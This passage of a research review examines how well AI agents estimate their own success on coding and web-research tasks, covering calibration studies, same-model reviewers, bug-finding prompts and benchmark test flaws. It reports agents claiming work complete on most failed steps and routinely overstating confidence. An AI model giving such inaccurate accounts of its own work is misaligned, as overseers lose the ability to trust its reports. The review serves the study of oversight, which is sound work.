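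Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, on trivia and multiple-choice questions, that also found many models were more overconfident after answering than before. One possible reason is that working on a task produces an answer or a patch that looks like progress even when it is wrong.

Some of the measured overconfidence may come from flaws in the benchmark's tests. Those flaws cannot easily explain why the Sonnet models became more overconfident during a run, because each task's outcome, including any error in it, is the same at every step.

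### How confidence develops during web research

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in more detail over the course of a run, using web research tasks. It tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and gave each one tool to search the web and another to read pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields. Each model attempted all 646 questions eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt, for a total of 25,840 runs. A language model compared the final answers with the known ones.

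The agent attached a confidence between 0 and 100 to every step. Li and colleagues compared these numbers with measures computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, such as perplexity, which is higher when those probabilities are lower. The confidence stated at the end of a run ranked successes above failures well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark (range 0.74 to 0.92). The probability-based measures were generally weaker. Methods that run the agent eight times and measure how much its answers agree also did worse in most cases.

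Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway mean only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent had to identify a school headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate (60%), then combined the two clues (55%), which led it to Francis L. Bartels. Its confidence rose to 85% when it opened the page about him, 90% when it looked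 for laureates from his school, and 95% when it confirmed the answer. The agent gave its early estimates during searches it later abandoned, and its confidence was lowest just before the search that worked.

To measure how often agents switch approach, the researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs annotated by humans, almost every switch the search found was real, but it missed about a quarter of all switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs had 8.5 switches on average. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark in the five steps before the last switch, but had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

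This pattern fits the explanation that changes of direction make earlier estimates less informative, but does not prove it. Steps after the last switch also come closer to the end of the run, when the agent is more likely to have found a page that settles the question, and that alone could make its confidence informative. An overseer also cannot wait for the last switch, because nobody knows during a run which switch will be the last.

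Final confidence was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. The agents were still considerably overconfident. In the runs that Li and colleagues used for this calculation, 31% of answers were correct, while mean confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end. The ECE was 0.46 and 0.34 respectively. Both values almost exactly equal the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, which can only happen if the agents were overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence.

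Even with a final AUROC of 0.85, the most confident runs were not safe to accept without review. Li and colleagues treated any run with a final confidence below 90% as a predicted failure. On average, this caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs were real failures. Given the average failure rate of 62%, these figures imply that about a third of the runs at or above 90% were wrong, which is far too many for an overseer who needs nine in ten to be right.

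### Retrying after the end or intervening midway

Low confidence can still help decide when an agent should try again. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods. In AUQ, the system checks the agent's confidence at every step. When it falls below 80%, the agent stops to reflect and make a new plan, and repeats this until its confidence recovers or it runs out of steps. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run without interruption. If its final confidence is below 90%, it starts over with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in total.

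The researchers counted all steps, including those spent on reflection and repeated runs. At a similar number of steps, restarting after a run ended gave higher accuracy than intervening midway, for both models and on all three benchmarks. Accuracy also rose with each additional restart.

The headmaster example suggests why intervening early might do little good. Confidence was below 80% in each of the first four steps, so AUQ would have prompted the agent to make a new plan each time, even though it was already changing its approach and was about to find the answer. Reflecting at that point uses up steps and may steer the agent away from a good idea.

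The result is stronger evidence for restarting than for the value of the confidence estimate. Besides timing, the two methods differ in their thresholds, in whether the agent keeps its earlier work, and in what it learns about its previous answer. A comparison with random restarts would show how much of the gain comes from the confidence estimate and how much from extra attempts. Restarting also addresses only low-confidence runs, so an overseer would need another way to find wrong answers given with high confidence.

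Other signals may be better for spotting trouble early. In a small experiment on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues used a newer model, GLM-5.1, to monitor GLM-4.7's runs for behaviour such as repeated searches that found nothing. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the monitor scored 0.81 and the agent 0.93. For most of the run, the agent's behaviour was a better guide than its stated confidence, but its final estimate contained information that a count of failed searches did not.

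### Comparing research questions with software

When a research question asks an agent to identify a person, the agent can check a candidate against each clue, and if everything fits, it has good reason to be confident. In software, a patch can appear to fit the description of a bug but still fail in a part of the program that the agent never examined. A coding agent's edits and commands also change the files that later steps depend on, while an abandoned web search leaves nothing behind. Li and colleagues reasoned that this difference should make agents change direction less often in coding and make their confidence midway through a run more informative.

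They tested the idea with three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on these tasks with its average over the three research benchmarks.

| Model | Tasks | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Web research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
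| Qwen3.5-122B | Web research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | Web research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Confidence during the run was clearly more informative on the command-line tasks, where half of the runs contained a switch, compared with 87% on BrowseComp. But most of the advantage was present 20% of the way through the run, and the figures rose little between then and 70%. Agents may have recognized from the start which tasks were easy, then learned little about how their own attempts were going. With only 89 tasks, differences of a few hundredths may also be due to chance.

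The two studies' results on software tasks are more alike than their headline results. Li and colleagues found that agents' estimates ranked successful runs above failed ones moderately well early in command-line runs, and that this ranking improved slowly until close to the end. Barkan and colleagues found better-than-chance ranking at the first tool call, and only four of ten models had improved significantly by the end. The large jump at the end of a run occurred mainly in web research.

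### How the question and the measure affect the results

The two studies also asked their agents to estimate different probabilities. Barkan and colleagues asked for the chance of resolving the issue with the remaining tool calls, which is the probability an overseer needs. The main instruction that Li and colleagues used asked how likely the current step was to yield valuable, relevant information. An agent may be right to give its first search a 70% chance, yet an overseer would learn nothing from that about the final result. The wording of the question may therefore explain some of the weakness of the midway estimates.

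Li and colleagues checked for this with one model on two benchmarks. In one variant, the agent stated before each tool call the probability that its current path would lead to the correct answer. In another, a separate call to the model estimated the same probability from the record so far. In both variants, the AUROC stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply at the end, as before. These results do not settle the matter, because both estimates covered only the current path. An agent that is about to change direction can rightly give its current path a low probability and then succeed on another. Hathidara had agents predict the eventual outcome instead, because a long task allows many valid paths and it is often unclear whether any one step is correct. Repeating the web-research experiment with that question would show how well the agents can predict the outcome halfway through.

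The studies also measured progress differently. Li and colleagues expressed each step as a share of the finished run, so the halfway point might be the sixth step of one run and the fortieth of another. This makes runs of different lengths comparable, but an overseer can't tell during a live run when it is half over. Barkan and colleagues compared estimates after the same number of tool calls, which an overseer can count. When an agent submitted its patch early, they carried its last running estimate forward to the later steps, so that every AUROC covered all the tasks. This keeps the late figures from describing only the longest runs, but it mixes estimates about finished patches with estimates about work still under way.

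A more serious limitation is that both studies report a pooled AUROC, which may largely reflect task difficulty. Barkan and colleagues ran each SWE-bench task only once per model, so they could not compute a within-task AUROC. Li and colleagues could have computed one because they had eight attempts per question, but their main results pool all the attempts.

They did make a partial check with GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp. They grouped the questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded and computed the AUROC within each group, once just before the last change of direction and once five steps after it.

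| Group | Successful attempts out of 8 | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0–2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 3–5 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 6–8 | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The later estimates ranked runs fairly well within every group, so difficulty alone cannot explain their value. The medium group provides the best test because its questions differ least in a model's chance of success, and its AUROC was the highest. However, the check covers only one model and one benchmark, and questions within a group still vary in difficulty. Neither study includes a comparable check for software.

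### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced many of those tested in both studies. The most recent models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues used GLM-4.7, which has had at least two successors. Several papers from September and October 2026 test later models, but they use different tasks and ask different questions, so they only partly replicate the earlier work.

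*Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, is the closest match for estimates made before the work begins. Each model saw only the task description and stated its probability of solving the task. On TBLITE, the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder TB2.1, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. All the models gave lower estimates on TB2.1, but their success rates fell by more. These figures are averages, so they don't show how well a model's estimates separated the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

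In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B on SWE-bench Verified and had each agent state its confidence at the end of the run in which it had written the patch. Averaged over the four models, this confidence was less well calibrated, and ranked successes above failures less well, than an estimate that also used the outcomes of the model's past tasks. The models solved between 31% and 59% of the tasks, and success rates in this range limit how many reviews even a good ranking can save. Under the idealized assumptions of the previous section, if an undetected error costs ten times as much as a review, an AUROC of 0.85 would let about 19% of patches skip review at a success rate of 59%, and about 3% at 31%.

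*AgentTime* (2026) includes the newest models in these experiments. After working on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark with hidden tests, the agents predicted their scores. Comparing predicted and actual scores shows how accurately an agent judges its work, although a predicted score is not a probability of complete success, since a program can pass some tests and fail others. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Their predictions were often close to 80% regardless of the true score, and correlated little with it across tasks. Because of this weak correlation, an overseer who subtracted 20 points from every prediction would still not know which programs were bad.

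Two later models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, and in several runs it predicted a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 underestimated its work most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. A correction fitted to one model could therefore make another's estimates worse. Opus 5 still made a large overestimate on a task involving php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language. Both models judged that the work had gone badly but predicted scores of about 70%, while the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

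Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted their scores in the same turn as the work, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted theirs in a separate turn. This difference may partly explain Opus 5's lower predictions, although GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its scores when asked separately.

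## Experiments in which a second instance of the same model judges the work

A fresh run of the same model does not carry over the working agent's reasoning, so it might notice what that agent missed. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly drawn tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task, with up to about 15 minutes per attempt. Other instances of the same model then estimated the chance of success, so worker and reviewer differed only in their instructions and what they could see and do.

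At every stage, the researchers let the reviewing instances read the repository but not change or run anything, so that no reviewer could see test results. In reviews made before the work began, this limit also kept the model from attempting the task and then judging its own partial solution. An instance reviewing a finished patch had no record of how the working agent had produced it, and had to judge whether the code would do what the task required by reading it.

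### Results before, during and after the work

The table gives each model's mean estimate and AUROC at every stage. The last row shows results when the reviewer was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The means in that row and in the row for estimates made before the work are the base rate plus the reported overconfidence, so they may be off by a point due to rounding.

| Stage | GPT: mean | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: mean | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: mean | Claude: AUROC |
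|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After, bugs first | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |

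The mean estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points above the base rates, and the estimates were little better than guessing at ranking correct patches above incorrect ones. Most of Gemini's estimates for finished patches were close to 100%, but only about 20% of those patches were correct, roughly the same as for its patches overall. An overseer who accepted only those patches would have accepted about four incorrect patches for every correct one.

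Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 30%. Kaddour and colleagues describe the agents as 5.5 times more likely to give a high estimate for a failure than a low estimate for a success. Much of that difference follows from the high average estimates alone, since a model that estimated 75% for every patch would never give a low estimate for a success.

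An overseer who ignored the reviewers and assigned every patch the model's base rate of success would get a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from any method used before or after the work were worse, at 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude.

### Whether estimates made before the work rank better

For all three models, the estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those from the standard review of the finished patch: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. This is odd, because an estimate made before the work can be based only on how hard the task looks, while a reviewer of the patch can also consider how well the attempt went.

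Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then judges how the patch looks instead of considering what could go wrong with the task. In one of their examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without being able to look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

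The results do not establish that estimates made before the work generally separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it. With only 35 successful patches for GPT, 27 for Claude and 22 for Gemini, each AUROC is imprecise. GPT's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences within a model is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues give some weight to the earlier estimate scoring higher for all three models, but if timing made no difference, that would happen in three independent comparisons one time in eight. These comparisons are also not independent, because the models worked on the same tasks.

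GPT's estimates also ranked the tasks better before the work than after it on a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which fell from 0.52 to 0.42. A random ranking would score the base rate. This measure uses the same 35 successes, so it adds little independent evidence. Detecting even Claude's difference of 0.09 with 80% probability would take a much larger experiment, with roughly 900 tasks if the two sets of estimates were independent. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731. Comparing the two estimates task by task would reduce the number needed if they tend to rise and fall together.

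Gemini's results during the work also fit poorly with the idea that less information is better. Its highest AUROC, 0.64, came at the halfway point and again at 75%, when the reviewer had seen much of the run. In one abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Kaddour and colleagues state without qualification that estimates made before the work discriminate better, which is a stronger claim than the data support. In another abstract on the same site, they write that these estimates tend to discriminate better and that the differences are not always significant.

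### Doubt during the work

Reviewing instances that read a partial trajectory gave estimates that fell over the course of the run for 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". This fall would be a poor signal for stopping a failing run, because the mean estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout. In the experiments by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models that did the work instead became more confident as they went.

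Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 points on runs that failed. The correlation was weak (r = −0.20, p = 0.04), and the other two models showed no significant relationship. With three models tested, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.04 by luck is about 11%. The AUROC figures suggest why Claude's estimates fell further on successful runs. A quarter of the way through, its reviewers still ranked successes somewhat above failures (0.62), but by the halfway point most of that difference had disappeared. An overseer who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped a slightly disproportionate share of the successful ones.

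At 75% of the run, Claude's mean estimate was 17%, ten points below its base rate. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's summary that all results show overconfidence. This pessimism doesn't help an overseer either, since the AUROC at that point was 0.52, close to chance. After the work was finished, reviewers who saw Claude's patches without the trajectories gave a mean estimate of 61%. These reviewers saw finished work and also didn't see the false starts that led to it, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes raised the estimates.

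### Asking for bugs before asking for an estimate

The standard prompt, given after the work was done, asked the reviewer to assess the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. The alternative prompt told it to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving its estimate.

The Open Library patch shows how large the difference can be. The standard reviewer gave it 85% because the added field followed the pattern of similar ones. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt traced the data further and found that the user would still not see the identifier. The search engine would now return it, but a function called get_doc builds the response from a set of fields that did not include it. This reviewer gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail. Both reviewers had access to get_doc and could have found the fault without running the program.

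In the paper's opening example, the same instruction did little to lower the estimate for a patch that added a missing method to an interface and also failed. The estimate was 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% for the finished patch. The reviewer told to find bugs reported minor concerns, decided that they did not affect the main use, and estimated an 85% chance of success.

Across the 100 tasks, the prompt lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also reduced the share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. With the prompt, a review took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

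The bug-finding prompt might lower ECE by reducing all of the reviewer's estimates, which improves calibration whenever estimates are too high. Or it might expose real faults, in which case estimates should fall further for bad patches than for good ones. To distinguish these explanations, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted each patch's bug-finding estimate from its standard estimate and averaged the drop separately for patches that passed and patches that failed.

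| Model | Mean drop, passing patches | Mean drop, failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt cost an extra $0.29 per patch and lowered the estimates almost uniformly, and the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on the failing patches, and the AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.09. The paper gives confidence intervals for seven results, and only the interval for Claude's AUROC of 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) lies entirely above 0.5. However, neither Gemini's nor Claude's difference in the table is significant. Bug-finding prompts may help some models rank patches, but there are too few data to be confident.

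An overseer can produce a uniform drop in the estimates just by recalibrating them. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes and uses it to convert each estimate into a corrected probability. This reduced the ECE of the standard estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

The ECE of 0.01 is probably too low to expect on new tasks. The paper mentions no held-out tasks, so the researchers may have fitted the curve and scored it on the same 100. When estimates carry little information, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and gives nearly every patch the base rate of the data it was fitted to, which makes calibration on those data close to perfect by construction. If the curve is fitted on 50 tasks and scored on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves will typically differ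 by about 8 points by chance, and the ECE will be at least about that large. (Cross-validation that pools all its predictions could also produce a very low ECE, because the errors of the separate parts cancel.) Even 0.08 would be far below 0.30, so the comparison with the bug-finding prompt still holds. But in this case Platt scaling gives the overseer little more than a constant estimate of 35%.

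The reviewers could only look for faults by reading the code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a bug-finding prompt that also has the agent test the code. The working agent receives this prompt up to three times after it submits a patch. The prompt tells the agent to assume that the patch is wrong, work out the correct result from the issue before looking again at what the code returns, and then write a throwaway script that compares the two. In the Open Library case, such a script would have requested a search result and shown that the identifier was missing.

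### Combining estimates, models and judges

Kaddour and colleagues tried combining the estimates made before and after the work, since the two rest on different information. Compared with the standard review, taking the lower of the two reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but hardly changed it for Gemini. They note that when the two estimates disagree, the lower one is usually right. With success rates of 22% to 35%, lower estimates would tend to be right whatever rule produced them.

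For ranking, taking the higher of the two estimates worked better than taking the lower for GPT (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.57) and Claude (0.65 versus 0.54), but not for Gemini (0.51 versus 0.53). The GPT and Claude figures are the highest for those models in the paper. A possible reason is that the higher estimate is low only when both reviewers had doubts, and shared doubts may be a stronger sign of failure. Taking the higher estimate also produces the most overconfidence, but recalibration can remove that. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the combinations, and the best of several combinations tested on 100 tasks will look better than it is.

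Agreement between different models was also a poor guide to success. Before the work began, GPT, Gemini and Claude all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's estimates at this stage averaged 99%, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success. Under the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and even then only 38% of the shared predictions were right. Correct agreements rose from about 11 tasks to about 17. Kaddour and colleagues interpret the change as productive disagreement, but it may have a simpler explanation, since lower estimates mean more predictions of failure and most patches failed.

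One suspected cause of the high estimates is that a model favours its own work. To check this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini each judge 25 patches from their own model and from the other.

| Judge | Patches by GPT: mean estimate | Patches by Gemini: mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points (p = 0.001) and Gemini by 19. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that GPT shows self-preference and Gemini the reverse. But GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks, by 13 points, so its apparent preference for its own work may largely reflect a real difference in quality. Both judges were also overconfident about the other model's patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the high estimates. Claude did not take part in this test.

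### How much faulty tests could explain

All of these results rely on the benchmark's hidden tests to determine which patches are correct. Deng and colleagues, who created SWE-bench Pro, say that people verified every task and that each has enough context to be solvable. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If the tests for many of those tasks rejected correct patches, the reviewers may have been right more often than their scores suggest.

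By this report's own calculation, if exactly 30 of the 100 sampled tasks are broken, wrongly failed patches could put each true base rate at most 30 points above the measured one. That would happen if the agent wrote correct patches for all 30 and the tests rejected every one. A milder assumption is that the agent passed none of the 30 broken tasks but wrote correct patches for them at the same rate as for the 70 sound ones. GPT's 35 successes out of 70 would then imply a true base rate of 50%.

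| Model | Mean estimate after the work | Measured base rate | Base rate, equal success on broken tasks | Highest possible base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 39% | 57% |

All three mean estimates are too high even at the upper limit, but Claude's is too high by only 4 points, which is too small a margin to rely on. A random sample of 100 tasks could easily contain 35 broken ones, and if the true share is 34.1%, as the engineers in OpenAI's audit found, Claude's highest possible base rate would be 61%, the same as its mean estimate. This objection does not affect the finding that Gemini is overconfident, and it very probably does not affect the same finding for GPT.

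The upper limit is also unlikely to be close to the truth, because some broken tasks fail correct patches while others pass incorrect ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 random tasks with examples of both kinds. In a task from the feature-management tool Flipt, the original developers had implemented the operator "is not one of" so that it did the same as "is one of". The tests pass only code that repeats this mistake, so a correct patch fails. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that ignores the requirement can pass. According to the post, lenient tests like these are the most common fault. They hide failures, so correcting them would increase the measured overconfidence.

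OpenAI's two reviews found lenient tests in 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Excluding those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark has tests that could wrongly reject good work. A commenter on the LessWrong post who audited the whole set found a similar range, 15% to 24%. Adding 24 points to each model's success rate would still leave overconfidence of 14 points for GPT, 31 for Gemini and 10 for Claude.

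Wrong labels also pull the AUROC towards 0.5, because some of the supposed failures are really successes. In the extreme case, 30 correct patches were wrongly failed. If their estimates were distributed like those of the other correct patches, the true AUROC for estimates made after the work would be 0.65 for GPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.58 for Claude. For estimates made before the work, it would be 0.72, 0.55 and 0.74. So bad tests could be hiding a moderate ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones, at least in GPT and Claude, but not a good ability to judge finished patches.

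Success rates have since changed much more than any of these corrections changed the estimates. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. A model that scored 80.3% with a mean estimate of 73% would be slightly underconfident.

### Why web research gave so much better results

In the web-research experiments, the confidence that agents stated at the end of a run had a mean AUROC of 0.85. *BrowseConf* (2025) found a similar pattern in other web agents. They were far too confident, and at most 53% of the answers they gave with 90% to 94% confidence were correct. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70% and more than twice the average when it was above 95%. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58 on finished patches. Subject matter alone does not account for the gap, since Li and colleagues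 also measured AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end of command-line tasks. Those figures come from different models and benchmarks, and from agents that judged their own runs.

One possible cause is that reviewers who see only the patch lack the working agent's record of which parts of the code it never looked at and which errors it failed to resolve. Several results are evidence against this being the main cause. Claude and GPT reviewers who had read three-quarters of the trajectory ranked outcomes no better than those who saw only the patch. In the web-research experiments, a separate call that read the record of the run showed the same late rise in AUROC as the agent itself. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested, among other things, how a complete record affects software reviews. Six models reviewed the work of GPT-5.4 in various forms, and none of them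 achieved its best balance between catching bad patches and accepting good ones with the full trace. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of the patches with missing behaviour when it read the full trace. However, these reviewers were different models from the agent, and mostly weaker. None of these studies ran a direct test on software, which would put the same question about the same patch to the working agent and to a fresh instance.

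Another possibility is that the hidden tests check requirements that the reviewer cannot know. A web-research question states every clue that the answer must fit, while a bug report may omit half of what the developers' tests require. The best evidence is in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, for which Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 55 wrong patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model then judged whether the issue text called for the behaviour that each patch got wrong. It judged that the text did so for 6 patches and did not for 32, rated 14 unclear, and left 3 uncoded. Reviewers accepted wrong patches least often where the issue did call for the behaviour. No person checked this coding. Shen and colleagues also selected patches whose faults the ordinary tests had missed, so unstated requirements are probably much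 rarer among SWE-bench Pro failures. Under the bound above, treating all 30 broken tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' set as wrongly failed would raise the AUROC to 0.65 at most, leaving most of the gap to 0.85 unexplained.

That makes the ban on running code the most plausible of the three explanations, although nobody has tested it on these reviewers. Some faults are hard to spot by reading code but obvious when it runs. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Django should accept only true or false as the value of a certain search option. The agent's patch checks whether the value is in the pair (True, False), which looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch also accepts 1. Running it once with that input would reveal the error.

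Guo and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because they kept each reviewer the same and changed only the evidence. When they added the results of the official tests, five of the six reviewers both caught more bad patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two classified all 122 patches correctly. But those tests also determine which patches count as correct, so the reviewers were in effect given the answer. The researchers then replaced the official results with evidence a real overseer could have, namely static analysis errors and tests generated by another model that failed on the unpatched code. With this evidence, the procedure caught 76% of the bad patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones. Running tests helped to the extent that they captured the right behaviour, and generated tests often did not.

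Shen and colleagues let their reviewers run code freely. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the 55 wrong Django patches and 35 correct ones, at three settings that control how much work the model does. At its highest setting, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. No other combination of model and setting accepted a smaller share of the wrong patches. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted. For Opus, it was 0.74 at the highest setting and 0.64 at the lowest.

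An AUROC of 0.74 is clearly better than 0.58, especially on patches whose faults were harder to find, but the comparison overstates the benefit of running code. Shen and colleagues used models several generations newer, and the patches came from a variety of agents. Given only the issue text, Opus could also reproduce two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes that did not appear in that text, so it knew many of these bugs from training. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses such reviews. Most importantly, every reviewer could run code, so the study does not show how much this contributed to the result. Repeating Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with half of the reviewers allowed to run the patch, and none given access to the hidden tests, would answer that question.

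## Completion claims and self-written tests checked against hidden tests

Agents rarely state a probability of success unless asked. In their final message, they usually just tell the overseer that the work is done or that their tests pass. Such a completion claim is still an estimate of success, though not a numerical one. Researchers can score it without a special experiment, because ordinary benchmark runs already record both the message and the hidden test results.

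*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a request that can take hours, such as upgrading an interpreter from one version of the Lua language to the next, and the agent starts from the code it left after the previous step. Across all models, 65% of steps failed. The researchers sampled 2,157 steps, about 140 failed and 95 passed per model, and had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the agents' last messages into four groups without telling it which model had written each message or whether the step had passed.

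In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named a specific problem and stopped anyway. It blamed the time limit in 3% and left no final report in 19%. After steps that passed, the agent claimed completion without qualification in 73% of cases.

### What a completion claim is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of the signal when the work is correct divided by its probability when the work is wrong. For these claims it is 0.73 / 0.52, or 1.4. Before the agent reports anything, 35% of steps pass, so the odds of success are 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54. A claim multiplies those odds by 1.4, which raises them to 0.76, a probability of 43%. When the agent ends in any other way, the probability falls to 23%.

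A likelihood ratio of 1.4 rarely changes a decision. With the 90% threshold from the earlier examples, a claim justifies skipping a review only if the base rate is already about 87% or higher.

The pooled figure does not show differences between models. Zeng and colleagues report failure rates after a completion claim for three of the models, and the other columns are calculated from those rates.

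| Model | Steps passed | Steps passed after an unqualified claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% | 1.3 |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% | 1.4 |

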